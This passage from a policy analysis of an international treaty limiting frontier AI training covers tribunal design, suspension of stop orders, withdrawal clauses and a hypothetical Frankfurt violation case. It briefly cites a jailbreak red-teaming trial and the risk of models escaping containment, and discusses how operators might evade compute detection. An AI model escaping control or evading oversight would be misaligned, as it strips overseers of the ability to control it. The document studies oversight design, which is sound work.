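| The agency's instruction to halt a run, or its finding that a model meets the capability test | The agency's tribunal | Annulment and compensation |
| The national authority's order and any use of force | National courts | The court sets the order aside or awards damages under national law |
| A measure by the EU's AI Office | EU courts | Annulment and damages |
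| A leak of company secrets | The tribunal for agency staff, national courts for national officials | Compensation |

If the tribunal annuls an instruction, the national authority should have to lift its order the same day. If the tribunal upholds it, a national court should accept the tribunal's technical findings but could still refuse to enforce the instruction on fundamental constitutional grounds. Some overlap is unavoidable, and a company may try both routes. Leaving everything to national courts would be safer under EU law, but judges in different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same data.

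### Building the tribunal

The treaty should let anyone whose rights may have been violated by an agency decision bring a complaint. That includes a data centre's operator, a developer that rents its chips, a customer whose files inspectors copied and an engineer they questioned. A company that merely wants the agency to act against a competitor should have no claim. Opinion 1/17 considered whether small firms could afford to bring a case, so the tribunal should waive its fees for university laboratories and small companies.

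The agency's own employees need a remedy too. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol II* (1981), a programmer in Karlsruhe wanted a German court to decide whether his job could end after five years. The judges accepted that he had to go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization instead. An AI agency could use the same tribunal from its first day.

For company cases, the agency should avoid the way the Patent Office ran its appeal boards before 2016. The head of the boards was also a vice-president of the office and took instructions from its president. The president proposed the boards' members for appointment, was consulted on their reappointment and could propose disciplinary action against them. Members served renewable five-year terms, compared with six years at the EU courts and nine at the Strasbourg court. The Federal Constitutional Court doubted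 that these rules had met the minimum standard, but found that a reform in 2016 had largely repaired the defects. The reform made the boards a separate unit and gave most of the office president's powers over them to a president of their own.

The AI tribunal's judges could serve a single nine-year term, with their own registry and a budget that the agency's director cannot cut. A committee of government delegates and serving or former judges could propose the candidates. The Patent Office has had such a committee, with three members from each group, since the reform. Some of the tribunal's members should be engineers, as on the office's technical boards, because a dispute over activity logs may depend on statistics that lawyers cannot check. The tribunal could also supply the panels that approve direct access to a data centre, but a judge who approved a visit should not later decide whether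 it was lawful.

The sample list of powers allows a 30-day halt with one extension, so an order can last at most 60 days. The patent boards normally issue decisions within three months of the hearing, a timetable the German judges accepted. An AI tribunal with the same timetable would rule after the halt had ended, so it should have to decide within 20 days of the complaint.

Within two days of a complaint, the agency should give the company the file, including the measurements behind its estimate and the method of calculation. Strasbourg case law requires a real opportunity to comment on technical evidence, especially when judges lack the knowledge to assess it themselves. Suppose the agency inferred 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations from electricity use by assuming that the chips were busy 90% of the time. If the company's records show 60%, the figure falls to 8 × 10²³, below the threshold of 10²⁴.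 That correction could win the company's case, but the company needs to know that the agency assumed 90% in order to challenge it.

The tribunal should also give written reasons. German constitutional law does not require them for a final judgment, but the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law do. The tribunal could still rule quickly by giving a short explanation on the day of the ruling and a full one two weeks later.

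### Paying for leaked secrets

The theft of a company's model is harder to undo than a wrongful halt to its chips, because the company can restart the chips but cannot make the model secret again. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor precedent because it exempts its organisation from liability when staff breach confidentiality. A commission can consider disputes over such breaches, but a company cannot bring a claim there on its own. EU law is more generous. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, an informant whose identity it had failed to protect. He bore the other half because he had also been careless.

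The main difficulty is proving who leaked a document, since it could have been an inspector, a national official, a hacker or the company's own staff. The agency could put a different hidden mark in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever held it. It should also log every access. If a leaked file carries the agency's mark or the log has gaps, the tribunal should presume that the agency was responsible unless the agency can show otherwise.

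The cap on financial duties limits what a victim can recover. If the agency's budget is €400 million and each party's other liabilities are capped at its annual contribution, total payouts on claims in one year could not exceed another €400 million without parliamentary votes. A leading company's model could be worth several times that, which is another reason inspectors should not copy model weights.

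### Whether an appeal suspends a stop order

Whether a legal challenge suspends an order affects safety more than any other part of the remedy. National rules differ. In Germany, an objection to an administrative order normally suspends it automatically, unless a statute excludes this or the authority orders immediate enforcement. An action in the EU courts suspends the contested measure only if a judge orders the suspension. If Germany's implementing law did not address suspension, a company ordered to stop training might be able to resume by filing an objection.

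The table assumes a company with 100,000 chips and a final ruling after 20 days. It uses the earlier figures for chip speed and the cost of idle chips ($4.8 million a day).

| Rule | Risk to safety | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | The company can perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations before the ruling, 69 times the threshold | Little, until it loses the case |
| No suspension | Little, if the national authority enforces the order | $96 million in idle chips if the order was wrong, plus lost time against competitors |
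| Interim ruling within 72 hours | A judge may wrongly let a dangerous run continue | $14.4 million before the interim ruling, and more if the judge wrongly keeps the order |

Automatic suspension would make the stop order nearly useless. Every company would appeal, because even a hopeless case would allow 20 more days of training. Even if the agency later won, it could not reliably undo the result, because the company could have copied the finished model.

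A rule that never suspends orders protects the public better, but it makes a mistaken order very expensive. It would also be hard to defend under the German minimum standard if the halt usually ended before the tribunal ruled. Compensation would help, but four or five mistakes of this size in one year could exhaust the capped sum.

The best compromise is for a duty judge, advised by an independent engineer, to decide within 72 hours whether to suspend the order until the final judgment. The order would stay in force until the judge decided. This deadline is realistic because French administrative judges have 48 hours to rule on urgent claims that an authority is violating a fundamental freedom. Under Eurocontrol's staff rules, employees could similarly go straight to the tribunal to ask it to suspend a decision, though that process was slower.

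The judge needs a test that weighs the risk of keeping an unlawful order against the risk of lifting a lawful one. Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful, and H the expected harm from the run if the order is lawful. Keeping the order for 20 days then causes an average unjustified loss of p × $96 million, while lifting it causes an average loss of (1 − p) × H. Lifting the order is better only if H is below $96 million × p/(1 − p), which is $144 million when p is 60%.

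If the company's only failure was reporting an ordinary run late, the expected harm H is close to zero and the judge should let the run continue. Now suppose a test has shown that the model can break into computer networks, and there is a 5% chance that someone will use it in an attack costing $10 billion. H is then $500 million, so the judge should keep the order stopping the run unless it is very probably unlawful. No judge will know these numbers precisely, and the formula leaves out harm that can't be measured in money, but it explains why the treaty should treat reporting failures more leniently than dangerous capabilities.

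The EU's own test for suspending an order would work poorly here. EU judges require proof of serious and irreparable harm, and they rarely accept a purely financial loss as irreparable. Under that test, most companies would lose at the interim stage however weak the order was. The treaty should instead require the judge to consider the strength of the case and the harm on both sides.

The judge could also let training continue on conditions. National officials might disconnect the cluster from the internet, and the company could not release the model until the final ruling. This would suit a dispute over the compute threshold but would be risky for a model that might be able to escape containment. If the judge misses the deadline, the order should lapse after a further 24 hours unless the company caused the delay. Otherwise the tribunal could effectively deny a suspension of the order by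 not ruling.

### Evidence from intelligence services

The best evidence of a secret training run may come from a satellite, an intercepted message or a spy inside the company. The government that collected it will want to hide the source. That government may also benefit from stopping a foreign competitor, so the tribunal cannot rely on its word alone.

A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the company in a closed hearing. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. The advocate normally cannot discuss the case freely with the client after seeing the material.

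Suppose a satellite showed a warehouse giving off as much heat as 8,000 chips would produce. The advocate could ask whether other equipment might explain the reading, whether two reports relied on the same source, and whether the government could safely disclose more. But only the company would know that a customer was using the building to render a film that week. If the company is told only that there is "evidence of unreported computation", it cannot offer that explanation, and the advocate will not know to ask about it.

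The Strasbourg court drew a similar line in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about terrorism suspects held without trial. A special advocate could make up for some secrecy if the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The procedure was unfair where the material disclosed to the suspects contained only general claims and the decision rested mainly on secret evidence. The court has been more flexible when liberty is not at stake. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), it found no violation when an official lost his security clearance based on evidence he never saw, partly because the Czech judges had seen all of it.

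A company's case is probably closer to *Regner*, but a treaty that offered only the minimum protections from that case would be open to challenge in other courts. In its second *Kadi* judgment (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a sanctions listing is adequately supported by facts. If the authorities withhold evidence from the court, the judges must decide without it.

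The AI treaty should guarantee a company that receives a stop order a summary of the evidence against it, stating the site, the dates and the approximate amount of computation. The tribunal must see the evidence itself, and it should disregard anything a government refuses to show it. A better solution is to use intelligence only to choose where to inspect. The agency can then base the stop order on logs and chips that inspectors found on site, which the company can contest openly. That will not work if the evidence has disappeared or the state blocks the visit.

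Even the choice of advocates would be contentious. American and Chinese intelligence services are unlikely to trust the same people, so each government might insist on approving anyone who sees its material. The company should at least be able to choose from several approved advocates, so that its accuser does not in effect choose its lawyer.

### The price of review

With a 72-hour rule, an appeal delays the agency only slightly, because the chips stay idle until the judge decides. Complaints about inspections should not delay the inspectors either. The tribunal can examine a visit afterwards and order the agency to destroy records it had no right to take.

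The loss of detection methods is harder to avoid. If a judgment reveals that the agency noticed an 11-megawatt load, the next violator may use several sites of two megawatts each. The tribunal can leave such figures out of its public judgments, but the company will have seen some of them in its own file. Over several cases, lawyers who represent many developers could learn roughly what the agency can detect. The agency would therefore need more than one method and should change its methods regularly.

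A rich company could also use litigation to exhaust the agency. It might contest every inspection, demand thousands of documents and keep the agency's scarce engineers in hearings. The treaty could allow one complaint per decision, limit the length of submissions and make companies pay the agency's costs for abusive complaints. These limits should not apply to requests for interim rulings, because a company may need several arguments to show that an order is wrong.

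Supporters of strong review reply that it makes cooperation easier in the long run. In *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy*, Alter (2025) describes a recurring pattern in the German rulings on Europe. The judges objected and set conditions, European institutions improved, and the judges then held back. After the 1974 ruling, the Court of Justice developed its protection of fundamental rights and the European Parliament became an elected body. Alter acknowledges that German pressure was not the only cause. She also considers the German court's more recent conflicts with the EU unproductive.

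In December 2009, 15 months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its terrorism list. The Council's sanctions committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review. In 2013, the Court of Justice still found that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, so an ombudsperson alone would probably not be enough for an AI agency.

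The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. A developer that trusts the tribunal has less reason to resist an inspection or hide a borderline training run. A parliament may also grant the agency stronger powers if it knows that judges will review their use. A company determined to train a banned model in secret has no interest in a fair hearing, so the agency must rely on detecting it.

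## Allowing states to withdraw

If a state distrusts the agency's tribunal, or sees a rival outside the treaty overtaking it, its last protection is to leave. French and German judges both treat the ability to leave as a reason to accept a treaty that limits national power. But for an AI agency, withdrawal is also dangerous, because a state that leaves can start the training runs that the treaty prohibits.

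### Two protocols against the death penalty

In September 2005 President Chirac asked the Constitutional Council whether France could ratify two treaties against the death penalty without amending its constitution. Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights abolishes the death penalty in all circumstances, including war. A UN protocol of 1989 also abolishes it, but lets states reserve the right to execute people for the gravest military crimes in wartime. On 13 October the Council held that France could ratify Protocol 13 without an amendment but would need one to ratify the UN protocol.

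The Council treated the UN protocol differently because it has no withdrawal clause, whereas a state can leave the European Convention and its protocols on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years. *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort*, by the senator Robert Badinter (2007), reprints the decision. In paragraph 5, the Council held that France infringes the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty if it irrevocably joins a treaty in a field inherent in that sovereignty. The UN protocol would have bound France even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence.

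The UN protocol does not mention withdrawal. Under general treaty law, a state can then leave only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997 the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that neither was true of the protocol, partly because governments had included an exit clause in another protocol to the same human rights covenant. North Korea tried to leave the covenant that year. The UN Secretary-General replied that it needed the consent of every other party, and by 2000 North Korea was cooperating with the committee again, according to the Assemblée nationale's report on the French amendment.

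An AI treaty should therefore state the right to withdraw expressly. If drafters leave it out to make the commitment look permanent, France could need a constitutional amendment to ratify the treaty, rather than just an ordinary law. France solved this problem in 2007 by adding a ban on the death penalty to its constitution, but few politicians would want to add a compute threshold.

The French rule covers only fields inherent in sovereignty. A footnote in the Assemblée nationale's report suggests that an irrevocable treaty outside those fields might be acceptable. A permanent duty to keep another country's trade secrets confidential could plausibly fall outside them. Inspections of private premises probably would not, given how the Council treated the criminal court's investigators in 1999.

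### Leaving a treaty and overriding it

In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, the German court called the member states "masters of the treaties". They had joined the EU for an unlimited time but could ultimately end their membership by a contrary act, according to a summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Verfassungsrechtliche Bedenken gegen Maastricht aus dem Weg geräumt* (1993). The EU treaties had no exit clause at the time, so some doubt remained about whether Germany could leave unilaterally.

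The Lisbon Treaty added a right to withdraw from the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) required transfers of power to the EU to be revocable in principle, and held that neither the other members nor the EU may prevent Germany from leaving. It observed that a departing state need not give reasons and can leave after two years even without an agreement on the terms. Only that state can assess whether it has followed its own constitution in leaving.

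The EU has far more power than an AI agency would, so the court might require less of an AI treaty. A clear right to withdraw would still help in Germany. When the judges let citizens challenge the procedure for approving the patent court, they reasoned that a state can rarely take back transferred powers on its own. A withdrawal clause would weaken that argument.

The German parliament can also pass a law that contradicts a treaty while Germany remains a party to it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) concerned a married couple's tax bill. Under a 1985 treaty with Turkey, Germany exempted wages that its residents earned there from German tax. In 2003 the Bundestag made such exemptions conditional on proof that the worker had paid the foreign tax or that the other state had waived it. The judges upheld the law whether or not it contradicted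 the treaty. They reasoned that power in a democracy is temporary, so one parliament may not bind the next. They also reasoned that only the executive can terminate a treaty, so the Bundestag must at least be able to pass a law that departs from it.

The Bundestag could similarly pass a law exempting German universities from an AI treaty's compute threshold, and German officials would have to follow it. Germany would still be in breach of the treaty under international law. The other parties could demand compliance or compensation, and after a serious breach they could suspend or end the treaty.

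Overriding a treaty is therefore a poor substitute for withdrawing from it, and may be worse for the other parties because it comes without a notice period. The 2015 ruling also applies to treaties with the rank of an ordinary statute. The court set apart treaties that fall under more specific articles of the Basic Law, including Article 24, which covers transfers of sovereign powers, so it is unclear whether the Bundestag could override an agency with direct power over companies.

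### How slow or conditional an exit can be

No court has set a maximum notice period. The French Council accepted six months' notice after a five-year lock-in, and the German court accepted two years' notice. A 12-month notice period for an AI agency would be shorter than the German one but longer than the French one. It would probably survive review in France too, because the Council's 2005 reasoning depended on whether France could leave, not on how quickly.

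The five-year lock-in is a weaker precedent than it seems. France ratified the European Convention in 1974 and was free to leave from 1979. According to the Assemblée nationale's report, most lawyers treat the protocols as part of the Convention, which would mean that France never faced a new five-year wait. A minority think each protocol starts a new five-year period. An AI treaty with a real five-year lock-in would raise a question that the Council may not have had to consider.

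According to the same report, even six months' notice would probably not help a president facing an immediate national emergency. Leaving the Convention would also mean leaving the Council of Europe, which would be very damaging politically. The Constitutional Council nevertheless found it sufficient that leaving was legally possible. Drafters can infer that an exit may be slow and politically damaging, as long as the state can complete it alone.

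Requiring a withdrawing state to give reasons should be safe if nobody else can reject them. Letting a tribunal or the other parties reject its reasons would be much riskier, because they could then keep the state in against its will. A very large exit payment could have the same effect. These are inferences, since neither court has ruled on such a clause.

### What states have done with exit clauses

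The table compares four arms control treaties. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

| Treaty | Notice | Condition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and explains them | North Korea, 1993 (suspended) and 2003 |
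| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same | None |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | The same | United States, 2019 |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 6 months, or longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | A full explanation of the reasons | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, December 2025; Finland, January 2026; Poland, February 2026 |

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the UN does not recognise this withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI treaty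 should require a state that cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. A state can evidently use the notice period to prepare for the day it ends.

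The five states that left the Ottawa convention all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they cited the threat from Russia. They gave the required six months' notice. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the convention, which has no suspension clause. Russia had similarly suspended New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, in 2023. An AI treaty should state that no party may suspend its duties unilaterally, except in response to another party's serious breach.

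Copying the Ottawa rule on armed conflict would be risky. France joined that convention without anyone referring it to the Constitutional Council, but the Council objected to the UN protocol in 2005 mainly because France could not withdraw from it in a national emergency, and war is the clearest example of such an emergency.

### Ninety days or twelve months

If the AI treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, a state that left with 100,000 AI chips could exceed the limit within seven hours, at the chip speed assumed earlier. Training a frontier model would take longer. Leading companies rarely publish the length of their newest runs, but DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the main training of DeepSeek-V3 had used 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which is about 54 days. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations,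 nearly 190 times the limit.

How much time other states need to respond depends partly on how quickly data centres can be built. Finke cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre will take 12 months. A gigawatt could power about 727,000 chips at the rate used earlier for the 11-megawatt warehouse.

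| | 90 days' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the state could perform in breach of the treaty during the notice | 3.1 × 10²⁶, or 1.7 runs of 54 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷, or 6.8 such runs |
| Day on which its first lawful run of that size ends, counted from the notice | 144 | 419 |
| The same, if it builds a gigawatt data centre during the notice | Too little time to build one | 372 |

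With 90 days' notice, if the remaining states started building on the day of the notice and matched the four-month construction record, they would finish only about 24 days before the departing state had its model. With 12 months' notice, they would finish almost ten months before the departing state had its model on day 419.

The extra time also helps the departing state, which could clean its data, test methods in permitted small runs and build the gigawatt centre. With about 827,000 chips, the 54-day run would take six and a half days. If newer frontier runs last twice as long as DeepSeek's, that would add 54 days to the slower run and about a week to the faster one. A long notice period therefore protects the other states only if they can see what the departing state is building and respond. The treaty could freeze new computing capacity in the departing state during the notice period,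 except for projects it had already declared.

Finke recommends four months' notice so that members can withdraw in time to stay ahead if a state outside the treaty obtains enough chips to reach the limit and starts building a data centre. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the construction takes. Four months is shorter than most treaties require, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

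A single notice period cannot serve both purposes well, but a clause could combine two: "A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, stating its reasons. No other party and no organ of the agency may reject them. The tribunal shall shorten the notice to four months if a state outside the treaty is building a data centre able to exceed the limit." The tribunal would control only the speed of the exit, so a state that failed to persuade it could still leave after 12 months. A court would probably find this easier to accept than a tribunal that could block the exit. A government that distrusts the tribunal may still refuse to accept a 12-month notice period.

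### Duties that outlast the notice

A departing state remains a party until its withdrawal takes effect, so inspectors can legally keep working. The treaty could require an immediate inspection of every declared data centre and a new count of its chips. But inspectors would still depend on national officials to let them in. North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors in December 2002, before it announced its second withdrawal. If a government expelled AI inspectors, the other parties would have to presume that it was already training above the limit.

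A state might also give notice of withdrawal because inspectors are about to find a violation. The treaty can keep it responsible for anything it did before leaving, even if the evidence appears later. The European Convention's exit clause includes such a rule, and the French Council accepted that clause. Drafters could also delay the exit while a challenge inspection is under way. Any delay should have a fixed limit, such as 60 days, because otherwise the other parties could keep a state in the treaty by requesting one inspection after another.

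Chips that the state imported as a member pose a harder problem. The nuclear treaty has a gap here because its standard inspection agreement ends when a state withdraws. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to require, as a condition of sale, that buyers return nuclear material and equipment if they leave the treaty. AI chip exporters could likewise require a buyer that leaves the AI treaty to return its chips or keep them under inspection. This duty could end after five years, when newer chips would have made most of the old ones much less useful. The time limit would also answer the French objection to irrevocable commitments.

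A government that has physical control of the chips can ignore a duty to return them. Finke mentions proposals under which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding them. This would be far more effective than a promise to return the chips. But if the keys also controlled chips that the state had made itself, a court might conclude that the state had no real ability to withdraw. It would be safer to limit the keys to imported chips and to write that limit into the treaty that parliament approves.

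A withdrawing state can easily give reasons, and having to do so did not restrain North Korea, which cited hostile US policy and a resolution by the nuclear agency. The statement of reasons is useful when the other parties can address the complaint. For example, if a state says it is leaving because a rival outside the treaty is catching up, the other parties can verify the claim and consider raising the limit for everyone.

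### Relaxing the limits instead of leaving

A state has less reason to leave if it knows how the treaty's limits will end. Finke surveyed a group of treaties on nuclear, biological, environmental and other risks and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most regulate only how a single state may withdraw.

Finke proposes an AI agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the compute limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

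These conditions are hard to write. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the treaty had promised to raise the limit once a system passed the first test, members would have relaxed it too early. A fall in AI accidents would be easier to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. An expert council could weigh all the evidence, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter.

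Raising a limit creates fewer constitutional problems than lowering one, because it removes duties from companies. Parliament could approve a maximum in the original treaty and let governments raise the limit towards it on the council's advice. Extending the agreement would prolong everyone's duties, so the Bundestag should vote on it unless the original approval act already allowed for a two-year extension.

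A fixed end date also satisfies the courts' wish for an exit, but companies would prepare for it. They could stockpile chips and data in the fifth year and start large runs as soon as the date passed, just as a departing state could at the end of its notice period. Raising the limit in several small steps would reduce the incentive to stockpile.

### Whether easy exit helps

Supporters of an easy exit argue that states will accept stricter duties if they can leave when circumstances change. The French case supports them. France had abolished the death penalty in 1981 and had no plan to restore it, but it could not immediately join the UN protocol against the death penalty because the protocol had no exit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states leave on three months' notice, yet it has about 190 parties, and in more than 50 years only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

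Critics of allowing withdrawal can point to the landmine convention, where five neighbouring states gave notice of withdrawal within two months in the summer of 2025. Those states were reacting mainly to Russia, which never joined, rather than to one another. With AI, one exit could more directly cause the next, because each state would fear that the others were about to gain an advantage. Suppose 20 states each have a 1% chance of leaving in any year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one leaves within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For the two leading AI powers, it is about 10%. If exits spread, the real risk is higher than this calculation suggests.

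Most of those withdrawals would do little damage, because few states could train a frontier model. The treaty should therefore continue after a small member leaves. If a leading AI power gives notice that it will withdraw, the remaining parties could meet within 30 days to decide whether to keep the limit, raise it or restrict chip exports to the departing state. Without this meeting, each government would have to guess what the others were planning, and might decide that it was safest to give notice too.

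Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if every state capable of frontier development had joined, because withdrawals from arms treaties have been so controversial. Omitting the clause would probably require a constitutional amendment in France, and in Germany it would give a complainant a strong argument. It would also be less effective than it seems, because a government determined to leave can stop cooperating whatever the treaty says. The other parties would then lose the 12 months' warning that an exit clause might have given them.

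## One suspected violation under three designs

Until a state leaves, all the safeguards apply to its inspections at once, and the delays can add up. The hypothetical case below follows one suspicion from the first alert to a halted training run. Its times are assumptions based on the deadlines and court cases described earlier, and the chip speed and prices are the same as before.

### The suspicion

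A cloud company has declared a data centre near Frankfurt, where it rents 4,000 AI chips to customers. It has not reported any training run above the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The declared chips and their cooling should draw about 5.5 megawatts, but the grid operator's meter has shown 14 megawatts for the past ten days. Sales records show that a sister company recently bought 6,000 more chips. Together, the 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which matches the meter reading.

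Neither record would be enough alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital campus. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power data cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate. Even together, the records have an innocent explanation, since the company may have rented the new chips to ordinary customers and forgotten to declare them. The agency therefore has grounds to inspect, but not yet to order a halt.

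In this case the suspicion is correct. The company is ten days into a 90-day run on all 10,000 chips. The full run would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 31 times the threshold. The agency signs its inspection decision at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, which is hour 0.

The 90-day figure comes from an Epoch AI researcher, who gave it as the upper end for recent large runs in a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, citing Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. Runs have probably become longer since. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate 90 days in mid-2024 would become about 200 by December 2026. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, in about 2027, because a longer run would miss too many improvements in chips and methods. The 90-day figure is still the better documented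 one, but for a 200-day run the percentages below would be a little under half as large.

### Hour by hour

The first design has every safeguard at full strength and none of the repairs. The second adds advance warrants, deadlines, preservation orders and interim rulings. In the third, the agency's own staff enter the building and give the company orders directly.

| Step | Full-strength safeguards | Safeguards with repairs | Direct agency access |
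|---|---|---|---|
| The German authority learns which site it is | Hour 0 | Hour 22 | No advance notice |
| The operator learns of the inspection | Hour 24 | Hour 24 | Hour 2 |
| Inspectors enter | Hour 120 | Hour 24 | Hour 2 |
| The agency decides on a halt | Hour 168 | Hour 36 | Hour 14 |
| The chips stop | Hour 720 (day 30) | Hour 60 | Hour 14 |
| Share of a 90-day run completed since hour 0 | 33% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

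With full-strength safeguards, the German authority spends a day examining the request and then gives the operator 24 hours' notice. The operator refuses entry on Thursday morning. The authority applies for a warrant, the judge asks for the evidence behind the agency's suspicion, and the government that supplied the sales records takes three days to release them. By the time the inspectors enter on Sunday, the operator has deleted the logs, so they need two days to reconstruct what the chips were doing. The authority orders a halt a day later. The company files an objection, which suspends the order until a court rules on day 30. A ruling by day 30 is a generous assumption, because a court that took three months would rule after the run had finished.

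In the repaired design, the agency first tells the authority only that it plans a visit in the Frankfurt region. It names the site at hour 22, and a joint team arrives at hour 24 with a preservation order. An advance warrant lets the team count chips and compare logs with the declaration. The team finds 6,000 chips too many. It applies to the duty judge at hour 26 for a warrant to examine the undeclared hall, and has the warrant by hour 32. The agency sends its instruction four hours later, and the authority uses its full 24 hours before ordering the halt.

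The authority could stop the chips at hour 36 with a provisional halt if it feared the run was about to end. The company could appeal, but the chips would stay idle for up to 72 hours while a judge decided whether to suspend the order, at a cost of $1.44 million. A company that hid 6,000 chips has a weak case for resuming, and nobody has tested its model, so a sensible judge would keep the halt in place until national officials had tested a saved copy.

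Direct access is fastest only if the operator lets the inspectors in. The timetable also depends on the agency keeping inspectors in Frankfurt. If the operator refuses, the unarmed inspectors need the German police, who need a legal basis in German law and probably a judge's approval. The agency would then have to start the national procedure after the operator had learned of the inspection. Mistakes would also cost more under this design if the treaty provided no interim ruling. If the inspectors misread the logs, a wrongful 30-day halt would leave the company with $14.4 million in idle chips.

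### What the delay costs

A delay of two hours is 0.1% of a 90-day run, five days is 5.6%, and thirty days is 33%. If the agency is equally likely to notice a run at any point, each percentage is also the chance that the run finishes before the chips stop. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by the harm the finished model would cause.

In the earlier example of a model with an expected harm of $500 million, the delay would cost about $167 million on average with full-strength safeguards, $14 million with the repairs and $3 million with direct access. The repairs would therefore achieve most of the saving that direct access would. This calculation assumes all the harm occurs at the end of the run, but a company can often use an unfinished model, so any halt must cover the saved copies as well as the chips.

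The result depends on the size of the cluster. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take nine days. Its chance of finishing first would be 28% with the repairs, 6% with direct access, and 100% under full-strength safeguards. A provisional halt at hour 36 would lower the 28% to 17%. Large clusters are the best argument for direct access, though the treaty could do more about them by requiring advance reports of runs from companies and continuous monitoring of the clusters.

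In the Frankfurt case, direct access stops the chips 46 hours sooner than the repaired design, but it makes ratification harder. Suppose it raised the chance of a three-year court delay, like the one over Germany's first patent court act, by ten percentage points. That would add about 2,600 expected hours without inspections, as much time as direct access would save in 57 cases. The comparison is crude, but the result would reverse only if there were implausibly many cases or most of them involved very large clusters.

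Faster detection could save more time than either design. If the grid operator sent its data monthly instead of daily, the agency would notice the load about 15 days later on average, or 17% of the run. German grid operators already record large customers' consumption every 15 minutes, so daily reports would require new legal authority more than new equipment.

### Proving the run afterwards

Only halting the run can prevent the model from being finished, but evidence can still support a fine or an adverse inference months later. For preserving evidence, the total delay matters much less than the time between the operator's first warning and when the records are secured. With full-strength safeguards, the Frankfurt operator has four days to delete records. In the repaired design, it learns of the inspection when officials arrive with the preservation order, although a leak could give it two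 hours' warning. Direct access gives no warning, but the company could later argue in a German court that inspectors collected the evidence without lawful authority.

Storing proof of the records outside the building would reduce the damage further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing network taps, devices that copy passing data, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each record, the taps calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching records to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

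If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are in total. An operator that had deleted its data could not answer the challenge, and the agency could draw an adverse inference against Germany if officials tolerated the deletion.

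With such a system in place, even a five-day wait for entry would do little harm to the evidence, but the run could continue during the wait. The taps also record only what enters or leaves the building, so a company that kept the finished model inside could leave few traces.

### Learning more without entering

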